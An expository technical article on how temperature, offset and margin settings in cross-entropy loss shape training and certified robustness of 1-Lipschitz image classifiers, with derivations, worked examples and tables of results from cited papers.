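# Temperature, offset and margin terms in the cross-entropy loss of Lipschitz networks

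## How a score gap becomes a guarantee, and the loss that shapes it

A Lipschitz network is a neural network with a known limit on how much its output can change for a given change in its input. In an image classifier, that limit turns the gap between the two highest class scores into a guarantee that the predicted class will stay the same if the image changes by less than a certain amount. The architecture fixes the limit, but the gaps result from training, and their size depends heavily on the training loss, the quantity that the optimizer reduces.

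Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. Many trained networks are vulnerable to them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz networks, notes that testing against known attacks gives no assurance about attacks that nobody has tried. A proof can cover every perturbation up to a stated size, and for a Lipschitz network it takes no more computation than one ordinary run of the model.

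### The Lipschitz constant

Write s(x) for the logits, the raw class scores that the network outputs for an input x. The network has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared differences. In a 1-Lipschitz network L is 1, so the output vector never moves farther than the input does.

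Lipschitz constants multiply when layers are stacked. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs from a first layer with constant L₁ are at most L₁·d apart, and a second layer with constant L₂ then puts them at most L₂·L₁·d apart. The constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The bias b has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, have constant 1. A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

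For an unconstrained network, the product of the layer constants is usually too large to be useful. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists two networks with identical layers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: one with 62% accuracy and a product of 0.99, and one with 80.5% accuracy and a product of 325. The product is also only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

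Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks avoid this by constraining each layer during training. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of every weight matrix so that its largest singular value cannot exceed 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the matrices orthogonal, which preserves the length of every vector, so the product bound stays nearly tight.

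### From margin to certified radius

The margin M is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one.

Adding a perturbation δ to a correctly classified image moves the logit vector by some Δ, and the Lipschitz condition gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖. The change in the gap between the true class and any one rival depends on only two coordinates of Δ. For a given ‖Δ‖, the gap shrinks most when the true logit falls by ‖Δ‖/√2, the rival's rises by ‖Δ‖/√2, and the other logits stay fixed. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2·‖Δ‖/√2 = √2·‖Δ‖, which is at most √2·L·‖δ‖.

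Every rival obeys the same bound, and every gap was at least M at the start. After the perturbation the margin is still at least M − √2·L·‖δ‖, which stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and built a training method on it.

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 1.1 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. A perturbation of length 0.2 can reduce the margin by at most 0.283, so at least 0.217 remains and the network still predicts "cat". The guarantee ends at length 0.354. The prediction may well stay the same under larger perturbations, since the network can change more slowly than its bound permits, but this is not guaranteed.

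If the same logits came from a network with L = 10, the radius would be 0.035, so a margin is meaningful only if L is known. Brau and colleagues compared a ResNet-56, a conventional unconstrained network, with a 1-Lipschitz classifier around one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz model had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

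Rescaling a finished network doesn't enlarge the radius either. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing the logits by a constant divides both M and L by that constant, so their ratio stays the same. Margins have to grow relative to L, which can happen only in training.

The literature also gives a radius for binary classifiers that have a single output f(x) and predict by its sign. A perturbation δ changes that one output by at most L·‖δ‖, so no √2 arises and the radius is |f(x)|/L, or |f(x)| when L is 1.

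The other formula is M/2, for several classes and L = 1. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, obtain it by bounding each logit separately. Each logit moves by at most ‖δ‖, so the difference between two of them moves by at most 2·‖δ‖. This is sound and needs a weaker assumption, but when the whole output vector is 1-Lipschitz, the resulting radius is about 29% smaller than the first formula gives. In the cat example, it is 0.25 instead of 0.354.

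A second result by Tsuzuku and colleagues explains the difference. If the layers before the last one are together 1-Lipschitz, the gap between the scores of classes i and j changes by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ times the change in the input, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the corresponding rows of the last weight matrix. Two rows of length 1 are √2 apart if they are perpendicular and 2 apart if they point in opposite directions. Opposite rows would break the 1-Lipschitz condition on the output vector as a whole, which is why that condition gives the better constant, √2.

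### Clean and certified accuracy

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong, so the usual measures count only correct predictions. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε, or equivalently with M ≥ √2·L·ε. This is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under the worst perturbation of size ε. Accuracy measured under actual attacks is an upper bound, because an attack may miss the worst case.

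For images with pixel values scaled to [0,1], the usual radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. In a 1-Lipschitz network, they require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. The cat photograph, with its margin of 0.5, counts at the first two radii but not the third.

These are small changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. A perturbation of length 36/255 could shift one value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all of them by about two thirds of a step.

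The table shows CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for AOL-Large (Prach and Lampert's largest model) and for two versions of LipNeXt by Hu and colleagues.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL-Large (2022) | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters (2026) | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with extra synthetic training images (2026) | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

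The smaller LipNeXt leads AOL-Large by more than 13 points in clean accuracy but trails it by almost six in certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Prach and Lampert attribute AOL's modest clean accuracy to training for high robustness, so the comparison reflects the choice of loss as well as the architecture.

### The loss and its two settings

Classifiers usually train on softmax cross-entropy. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

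pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. With two classes the loss is log(1 + exp(−M)), which falls as the margin M grows but never reaches zero. An unconstrained network can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits, but the Lipschitz constraint prevents a 1-Lipschitz network from doing so, and the default settings cause problems as a result.

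Prach and Lampert train with a more general form:

loss = t · CE( softmax( (s − u·y) / t ), y ).

Here CE is cross-entropy, s is the logit vector and y is the one-hot label vector, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The temperature t sets how wide a margin must be before an example stops contributing much to training. The offset u lowers the true class's logit during training, so the network needs a larger margin before the loss becomes small. Plain cross-entropy, the default in common software, has t = 1 and u = 0. At test time, the certificate uses the raw logits, without t or u.

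The offset is the older of the two. Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2·c·L to every logit except the true one, where c is the radius they wanted to certify. Adding a constant to all logits does not change the softmax output, so this is equivalent to subtracting u = √2·c·L from the true logit. That value of u may not be the best choice.

The factor t in front of the formula keeps gradients similar in size when t changes. If p is the probability of the true class after the shift and the division, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true logit is −(1 − p), which lies between −1 and 0. Without the factor, the derivative would be −(1 − p)/t, and at t = 1/64 its magnitude could be as large as 64.

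With two classes and a margin of 0.5, plain cross-entropy gives p = 0.62 and a derivative of size 0.38, so the example still has a moderate effect on the weights. Lowering t to 1/4 raises p to 0.88 and reduces the derivative's size to 0.12. Adding an offset of √2 at that temperature, the combination Prach and Lampert chose for their main experiments, lowers p to 0.03 and raises the derivative's size to 0.97. The network's output is identical in all three cases, but the pressure to widen the margin differs by up to a factor of eight.

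### Two meanings of "low temperature"

Prach and Lampert divide the logits by their temperature, t, while Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by theirs, τ. A "low temperature" therefore means opposite things in the two papers, and advice about temperature from one needs converting before it applies to the other. In the limit of small temperatures that Béthune and colleagues describe, the logits shrink towards zero before the softmax, which favours large certificates over accuracy. This is the limit of large t in Prach and Lampert's notation.

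The convention from here on is division by t, so t = 1/τ. For example, τ = 4 in the multiplying convention gives

CE( softmax(4·s), y ) = CE( softmax( s / (1/4) ), y ),

which is t = 1/4 with u = 0. One difference remains. Béthune and colleagues put no balancing factor in front of the loss, so at τ = 4 their gradients are four times those of the general formula. They compensate through the learning rate, the size of each training step, which they halve whenever τ doubles.

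Chiron and colleagues also write τ, but they divide by it, again with no factor in front, so the letter alone does not identify the convention. They then fold the temperature into the Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz network at t = 1/4 gives the softmax the same inputs as a 4-Lipschitz network at t = 1 whose logits are four times as large. An offset must scale the same way, so u on the original logits becomes 4u on the enlarged ones. The certified radius is the same in both descriptions because M and L are both four times as large in the second.

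## Why plain cross-entropy behaves differently under a Lipschitz constraint

An unconstrained network can keep scaling up its logits, so longer training can keep bringing its cross-entropy closer to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep scaling its logits, so at the default temperature its loss settles well above zero even when it classifies every training example correctly.

### An unconstrained model on two points

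Béthune and colleagues give an example with two inputs on a line, x = −1 with label −1 and x = +1 with label +1. The model f(x) = Wx + b predicts the label from the sign of f(x). For a single output, the loss on an example with label y is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)/t)), which is the two-class formula with y·f(x) in place of the margin.

With b = 0 and t = 1, each point has loss log(1 + exp(−W)). Any positive W classifies both points correctly. The loss is 0.313 at W = 1, 0.127 at W = 2 and 0.000045 at W = 10, and it keeps falling toward zero as W grows, but no finite W reaches zero. The decision boundary stays at x = 0, at distance 1 from each point, so the loss falls only because W, the model's Lipschitz constant, increases.

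In practice the growth is easy to miss. The derivative of the loss with respect to W shrinks almost as fast as the loss itself, so gradient descent becomes very slow. Béthune and colleagues found that first-order methods, which use only the gradient, have difficulty making the outputs grow much, while second-order methods, which also use curvature, diverged in 64-bit arithmetic, as the theory predicts. They suggest that slow optimizers and 32-bit rounding have kept most practitioners from noticing the problem.

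### What a loss near zero requires

The same paper proves a general version. If the average training loss of a sequence of unconstrained networks tends to zero on a dataset containing at least two different inputs with different labels, then the Lipschitz constant tends to infinity, the norm of at least one weight matrix tends to infinity, and the predicted probabilities tend to 0 or 1.

The average cross-entropy loss can tend to zero only if every example's loss does, because no example has a negative loss. The output must therefore go to +∞ on an example of one class and to −∞ on an example of the other. The distance between those two inputs is fixed, and the network's Lipschitz constant is at least the change in output divided by that distance, so the constant must grow without bound. Since the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, at least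 one layer's constant must grow too.

The required Lipschitz constant grows only logarithmically as the loss shrinks. On the two points above, a loss of 0.01 requires W to be about 4.6, and a loss of 0.0001 requires about 9.2. Each hundredfold reduction in the loss adds roughly 4.6 to the Lipschitz constant.

Béthune and colleagues looked for this growth in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST handwritten digits. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they recorded the largest spectral norm, or largest singular value, among the weight matrices. Validation accuracy passed 98% after the first epoch and then moved between 98.5% and 99.5%. Over 25 epochs, the largest spectral norm grew fivefold, with no sign of levelling off. The growth was worse with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, even though Adam's learning rate was a hundred times smaller.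 The weights kept growing long after accuracy stopped improving, but this is one small network on an easy task, and the largest layer norm is not the network's Lipschitz constant.

The divergence comes from the shape of the loss. The hinge loss, max(0, m − y·f(x)), is zero once every example has a margin of at least m, so an unconstrained network can minimize it with finite weights. Cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the margins grow, so if the network can fit every example, no finite weights minimize it.

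### Where the weights go as they grow

Gradient descent does not scale the weights up blindly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that after k steps the weight vector is

w(k) = ŵ · log k + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The length of w grows without limit, and its direction tends to that of ŵ.

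This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2 when the weight vector w has length 1. Their gradients are roughly proportional to exp(−1) and exp(−2), a ratio of 2.7. At length 10, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. As w grows, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient, and the direction of w comes to depend on them alone.

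This is very slow because the loss falls in proportion to 1/k, but the gap between the current margin (per unit of weight norm) and the best possible one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log k. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the weight norm rose from 13.6 to 27.5, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger logits increase the loss on each remaining mistake.

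Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extend the result to deep networks in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*. Their theorem covers many common architectures, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It uses the exponential loss and applies once the training loss is small enough. The norm of the parameters again diverges, while their direction converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. The optimizer determines which margin that is. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, show that Adam favours a margin relative to the largest single parameter, while Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, favours one relative to the layers' spectral norms.

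These results do not supply a useful certificate. In a linear binary classifier, the length of w is the Lipschitz constant, so the maximum-margin direction also gives the largest certified radius. In a deep network, however, these theorems measure the margin relative to the size of the parameters rather than the network's sensitivity to its input.

### Temperature in an unconstrained network

Dividing the logits by t has the same effect as dividing the last layer's weights and biases by t. An unconstrained network can cancel this by making that layer t times larger. Every loss value that is possible at one temperature is therefore possible at any other, with the same predictions, and the infimum is the same for all of them. In the linear setting of Soudry and colleagues the final direction is the same as well, because a change of temperature amounts to rescaling the inputs and the step size,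 and neither affects the direction of ŵ. (Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would break the equivalence by putting a price on the larger layer.)

A fixed temperature can still change the result of a finite training run by changing the path that the optimizer takes. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that its logits grew much faster at a high temperature than at the baseline temperature. A high temperature makes all the predicted probabilities nearly equal at first, and larger logits compensate by making them differ more.

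Networks trained from small initial logits, which is equivalent to a high temperature, often had similar accuracy to the baseline but different internal structure. For the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the logits for the whole dataset spanned 72 independent directions instead of 99. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, the number fell from 947 to 128. The last layers of these networks also transferred less well to images from other datasets. Temperature changed which solution the optimizer found but did not change the attainable loss.

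*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) measures how temperature affects accuracy over a thousandfold range. The table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Temperature t | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05 | 70.39 | 54.53 |
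| 1 | 94.26 | 74.58 | 62.93 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 78.21 | 64.70 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 77.14 | 61.46 |

Going from t = 1 to t = 100 changes accuracy by less than three points on every dataset. Accuracy drops more at t = 0.1, where Xuan and colleagues report a substantial risk that training fails to converge. Their loss has no balancing factor, so a lower temperature also means larger steps. To separate the two effects, they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison of t = 0.5, 1 and 50 with a learning rate ten times smaller. The convergence speeds became more similar, but t = 50 still gave the best result. They attribute the remaining difference to the direction of the gradient, which a low temperature concentrates on the strongest wrong class. Temperature made almost no difference in a transformer pretrained on a large dataset, where CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.5% at every temperature tested.

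Xuan and colleagues found that a high temperature protected the ResNet-50 against a standard gradient-based attack, but not against targeted attacks, which steer the input towards one chosen wrong class. Under the standard attack, the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0% at t = 1 and 94.3% at t = 100. They explain that an untargeted attack on the high-temperature network gets only a weak gradient with no clear direction, so it has trouble finding adversarial examples that still exist.

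### A floor under the loss

Under a Lipschitz constraint the last layer can no longer cancel the temperature. Consider two training points of opposite classes at distance d, and a 1-Lipschitz network with a single output f. Let a be the output on the positive point and b be minus the output on the negative point, so that both are positive when the network is right. The output can change by at most d between the two points, which means that

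a + b ≤ d.

Write ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z/t)) for the loss at margin z, without the balancing factor t in front. This function is convex, so the average of ℓ(a) and ℓ(b) is at least ℓ((a + b)/2). It is also decreasing, so that value is at least ℓ(d/2). Hence

average loss ≥ log(1 + exp(−d/(2t))).

The network reaches this floor when its boundary is midway between the points and its output changes at the full permitted rate between them. For the points −1 and +1, where d = 2, the function f(x) = x meets both conditions. It is the best 1-Lipschitz function for this problem at every temperature, with a certified radius of 1 at both points, but its loss varies greatly with temperature.

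| Temperature t | Lowest average loss | Probability of the true class | Size of the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1/2 | 0.127 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1/4 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 1/8 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The last column uses the general formula with the balancing factor, where the derivative has size 1 − p. The losses equal those of the unconstrained model at t = 1 with W equal to 1, 2, 4 and 8. Training moves an unconstrained network down the table, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network stays in the row set by the chosen temperature.

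The floor depends only on the ratio d/t, and at a fixed t it is higher for points that are closer together. At d = 0.5 and t = 1 it is 0.576, not far below the 0.693 that a network gets by outputting zero everywhere. In a larger dataset with equally many examples in each class, we can pair each positive example with a negative one, and the average loss is at least the average of the pairs' floors. If the network has two logits instead of one output, the gap between them can change by up to √2 times the distance between the points, so d/√2 replaces d/2 in the formula. At d = 2 and t = 1, this lowers the floor from 0.313 to 0.218.

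The floor on the loss does not limit accuracy, since dividing any network by its Lipschitz constant leaves all its decisions unchanged. Béthune and colleagues suggest that researchers may have mistaken a loss that stops falling for a lack of expressive power.

### A minimum that exists, and gradients that remain

Béthune and colleagues prove that, for any temperature, some 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs minimizes the cross-entropy loss. A lower bound on the loss doesn't guarantee this by itself. They take a sequence of functions whose losses approach the infimum. If the outputs grew without bound, the Lipschitz condition would eventually force each function to have a single sign across the whole input set. The functions would then misclassify every example of one class by a growing amount, and the loss would rise. The outputs must therefore stay bounded, so by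 the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem a subsequence converges to a 1-Lipschitz function, which attains the minimum.

The theorem covers all 1-Lipschitz functions, so a particular architecture may only come close to the minimizer. Still, the constraint gives training a finite target that depends partly on the temperature, whereas training an unconstrained network for longer always increases the weights and lowers the loss.

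Bounded outputs also keep each example's gradient away from zero. If no output exceeds B in absolute value, then at t = 1 no example's probability can exceed 1/(1 + exp(−B)), and the derivative of its loss with respect to the output has absolute value at least 1/(1 + exp(B)). Béthune and colleagues use this to show that, at every minimizer, each training example's gradient is larger in size than the same positive constant. In the two-point problem at t = 1, each example's derivative has absolute value 0.27 at the optimum. A steeper slope would lower the loss on both examples, but the constraint limits the slope to 1.

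With more data, the gradients of different examples also oppose each other, and training stops making progress when they cancel. Optimization is then noisy, because each small batch has a sizeable gradient even when the average over the dataset is zero, so Béthune and colleagues expect oscillation near the minimum. The guarantee is also weaker at low temperatures. With t in the formula, the lower bound becomes 1/(1 + exp(B/t)), and the actual derivatives in the table shrink quickly. At t = 1/8 the remaining derivative is 0.0003, which is positive but of little practical use.

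### More classes raise the floor

With many classes the true class competes against the sum of all its rivals. If it leads each of K − 1 equal rivals by a margin M, its probability is

p = exp(M/t) / (exp(M/t) + K − 1).

A margin of 1 is large for a 1-Lipschitz network, since it certifies a radius of 0.707 and the largest radius usually tested is 0.42. At t = 1, this margin gives the true class a probability of 0.23 with 10 classes and 0.027 with 100, so the losses are 1.46 and 3.62. A network that assigned every class the same probability would have losses of 2.30 and 4.61. Classifying the example correctly with this margin therefore reduces this initial loss by a little over a third with 10 classes and about a fifth with 100.

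Training for longer may not help. If a dataset has one example of each class, all √2 apart, no 1-Lipschitz network can give every example a margin above 1. The convexity argument for two points carries over, so the lowest average loss that any such network can reach at t = 1 is 1.46 with 10 classes and 3.62 with 100. Raising the probability of the true class to even one half at this temperature would require a margin of 2.2 with 10 classes and 4.6 with 100.

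The same effect occurs in any architecture that limits the gaps between class scores. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes a classifier that computes each class score with a Choquet integral, which combines several features into one number between 0 and 1. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 1, so with 10 classes and t = 1 the probability of the true class cannot exceed 0.23. For this reason, the paper places useful temperatures well below 1. The limit on the logits creates the same need for a low temperature as in a Lipschitz network, although the model is not one in the sense used here.

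A 1-Lipschitz network at the default temperature can have a high loss on examples that it classifies correctly and certifies well, and those examples keep influencing the weights. With 100 classes and equal rivals, the loss derivative has size 0.973 for an example with a margin of 1 and 0.991 for a misclassified example with a margin of −0.1. The first example is already certified at all the usual radii, but plain cross-entropy still gives it a derivative 98% as large as the second's.

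## Temperature: which examples the loss works on

When a 1-Lipschitz network is trained with plain cross-entropy, the loss gives examples the network already certifies almost as much weight as those it misclassifies. The temperature controls how that weight is spread across examples, which affects the function that training produces. Brau and colleagues describe the losses used for Lipschitz networks as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget". The budget is fixed because the Lipschitz condition limits the combined margin of two examples from opposite classes, so a larger margin on one can force a smaller margin on the other.

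### Temperature as a Lipschitz constant

Take any 1-Lipschitz function s and define g = s/t. The output of g moves at most 1/t times as far as the input, so g is 1/t-Lipschitz. Multiplying any 1/t-Lipschitz function by t gives a 1-Lipschitz function again. Each function in one set therefore has exactly one partner in the other, and the two partners have the same loss:

CE( softmax(s/t), y ) = CE( softmax(g), y ).

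Training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature t is equivalent to training a (1/t)-Lipschitz network with plain cross-entropy. The balancing factor t in front of the general formula multiplies every loss by the same positive number, so it doesn't change where the minimum is. Corresponding networks in the two problems make the same predictions and have the same certified radii.

In code, the second version needs only a fixed multiplication by 1/t after the last layer. Béthune and colleagues point out that one can tune either quantity. Chiron and colleagues tested fixed settings from L = 1 to L = 128, which correspond to temperatures from 1 to 1/128.

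At a lower temperature, the certified radius is still M/(√2·L), so the proof behind the certificate still holds. But the softmax inputs can change more steeply from one image to the next. An unconstrained network has no limit on this steepness, so Béthune and colleagues compare it to a 1-Lipschitz network trained in the limit of small t.

Dividing the logits of a trained network, by contrast, changes neither its predictions nor its certified radii. Practitioners do this to improve calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and its accuracy.

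Chiron and colleagues compared rescaling a trained network's logits with training at a larger Lipschitz constant. A trained 1-Lipschitz network was best calibrated when they multiplied its logits by about 1.85. When they trained a separate network for each Lipschitz constant, the best calibrated one had L ≈ 32. They attribute the gap mainly to the 1-Lipschitz network's much lower accuracy, which justifies less confidence and so calls for less rescaling. Training with the larger constant produced a more accurate function, which rescaling the 1-Lipschitz network could not have recovered.

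### The weight on each margin

With two classes and the balancing factor in place, the loss is t·log(1 + exp(−M/t)). Its derivative with respect to the margin has size

w(M) = 1 / (1 + exp(M/t)).

This is the example's gradient weight. The batch gradient is the sum of the directions that would raise each example's margin, weighted by w. The table gives the weight for a misclassified example, a correct one with a moderate margin, and a correct one with a very large margin.

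| Temperature t | M = −0.5 | M = 0.5 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.378 |

At t = 1/4, the misclassified example has about seven times the weight of the moderate one and about 2,600 times the weight of the one with margin 2, so training works almost entirely on errors and near-errors. At t = 4, the misclassified example has only 1.4 times the weight of the example with margin 2, even though the latter's certified radius of 1.41 is already more than three times the largest radius usually tested.

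An example's weight depends only on the ratio M/t, so the temperature sets the scale for margins. The weight falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as the margin rises from −2t to 2t. At t = 1/4 that range is −0.5 to 0.5, which contains many of a 1-Lipschitz network's margins. At t = 4 it is −8 to 8, and nearly every example is close enough to the middle to have a weight near one half.

With more classes, a given temperature behaves like a higher one. The true class reaches a probability of one half, and the weight falls to one half, at a margin that shrinks only in proportion to t. Even at t = 1/4, an example with 99 rival classes of equal logit has more than half of the maximum weight until its margin reaches 1.15.

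The temperature also determines how the loss divides its weight among the wrong classes. The derivative with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, so the loss pushes down two wrong logits of 0.6 and 0.1 in the ratio exp(0.5/t). This ratio is 7.4 at t = 1/4, 1.6 at t = 1 and 1.1 at t = 4. These values quantify the concentration on the strongest wrong class that Xuan and colleagues noted at low temperatures. The more even split at high temperatures is a disadvantage for certification, because the certified radius depends only on the strongest wrong class and pushing down the others does not enlarge it.

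In *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018) had already found the same division between hard and easy examples for classifiers whose last-layer features and class weight vectors all have length 1. This constraint bounds the logits but not the network's Lipschitz constant. Their loss has no balancing factor, so as t approaches zero, the gradient of a misclassified example generally grows without limit, while that of a correct example shrinks to zero. At high temperatures, all the gradients become small and similar in size.

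Zhang and colleagues found that very high and very low temperatures both have drawbacks. A very high temperature does not prioritize misclassified examples, which makes training inefficient and can keep it from converging. With a very low temperature, an example gets almost no further updates once it crosses to the correct side, so it stays near the decision boundary. In a Lipschitz network, such an example would be classified correctly but with a small certified radius. They therefore train at a low or medium temperature first, which removes most of the errors, and then fine-tune at a higher one, which moves the remaining examples away from the boundary. They wanted compact groups of features for tasks such as image retrieval and did not measure certificates.

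### High temperature: the largest average margin

When the outputs are small compared with t, the loss is almost a straight line. For a classifier with a single output f, write z = y·f(x). The Taylor expansion of the loss, without the balancing factor, is

log(1 + exp(−z/t)) = log 2 − z/(2t) + z²/(8t²) − …

The first term is the same for every function, and the third shrinks faster than the second as t grows. Minimizing the average loss therefore becomes maximizing the average of y·f(x). For a 1-Lipschitz network, this is the average certified radius, with the radius counted as negative when the prediction is wrong. Béthune and colleagues call this average the mean certifiable robustness.

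If the two classes are equally common, the quantity to maximize is half of

(average of f over class +1) − (average of f over class −1).

The largest value a 1-Lipschitz function can give this difference is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the classes. If each class is a pile of soil of the same total weight, spread over the positions of its examples, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of soil multiplied by how far it moves.

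If a transport plan moves mass from x to x′, the Lipschitz condition gives f(x) − f(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖. Averaging this inequality over the whole plan shows that the difference between the class averages of f can't exceed the average distance the mass moves. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, the difference for the best f equals the smallest average distance of any plan. For one example at +1 and one at −1, that distance is 2, and f(x) = x reaches it.

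A 1-Lipschitz classifier can maximize the average margin and still get almost half its predictions wrong, even on data that another 1-Lipschitz function separates perfectly. Béthune and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are two non-overlapping classes on a line for which every 1-Lipschitz function that maximizes the average margin has an error rate of at least 1/2 − ε.

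For example, suppose 20 positive examples lie at 0, 4, 8, …, 76 and 20 negative ones at 3, 7, 11, …, 79. The optimal transport plan moves every positive example 3 units to the right, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 3. To attain this distance, f must fall by 3 between each positive example and the negative one that follows. The next positive example is only 1 unit further, so f can rise by at most 1 before reaching it. f is therefore at least 2 lower at each positive example than at the previous one.

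The classifier has to separate the classes with a single threshold on f. It gets both members of a pair right only if the threshold lies inside that pair's fall, and otherwise it gets exactly one right. At most two falls can contain the same threshold, so at most 22 of the 40 predictions (55%) are correct, whatever constant we add to f. A function with a boundary midway between each pair of neighbours gets all 40 right, with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for each, but its average margin is only 0.55, compared with 1.5 for f.

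The same weakness appears on a less contrived dataset, "two moons", a standard toy problem in which the classes form two interlocking crescents. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, trained a network on it to maximize the difference between the class averages. The crescents are easy to separate, but accuracy was poor because the objective pushes the class averages apart without reducing the overlap between the two classes' outputs. Serrurier and colleagues add a weighted hinge term to this Kantorovich–Rubinstein objective. According to Béthune and colleagues, adjusting that weight or the margin of the hinge loss has much the same effect as adjusting the temperature.

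With K classes, expanding the cross-entropy for large t gives approximately log K − (s_y − s̄)/t, where s_y is the true class's logit and s̄ is the average of all K logits. Training then raises the true class's logit relative to the average rather than relative to the largest other logit. These are equivalent with two classes, but with a hundred the loss can fall considerably while the largest other logit stays close to the true class's.

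Certified accuracy counts the examples that reach a chosen margin, so a margin ten times larger doesn't raise it further, as it would raise an average. Brau and colleagues advise that a larger t helps certified accuracy at larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. The limiting case shows that this benefit must stop at some t, because an example has to be classified correctly to count at any radius. In the CIFAR-10 runs by Chiron and colleagues, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was already lower at t = 1 than at t = 1/4.

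### Low temperature: the fewest training errors

As t approaches zero, the gradient weight tends to 1 for every misclassified example and to 0 for every correct one. Béthune and colleagues state that the minimizer then approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training data. If the training set is finite and identical inputs always have the same label, a low enough temperature removes every training error.

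Let d be the smallest distance between two training examples of opposite classes. Define f(x) as half of the distance from x to the nearest negative example minus half of the distance to the nearest positive one. This function is 1-Lipschitz and gives every training example a margin of at least d/2, so its average loss is at most log(1 + exp(−d/(2t))). Any function that gets even one of n examples wrong has an average loss of at least (log 2)/n, because an example with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least log 2. Once t is low enough that the first bound is below the second, the minimizer makes no training errors. With 50,000 examples and d = 1, any temperature below about 0.045 is low enough.

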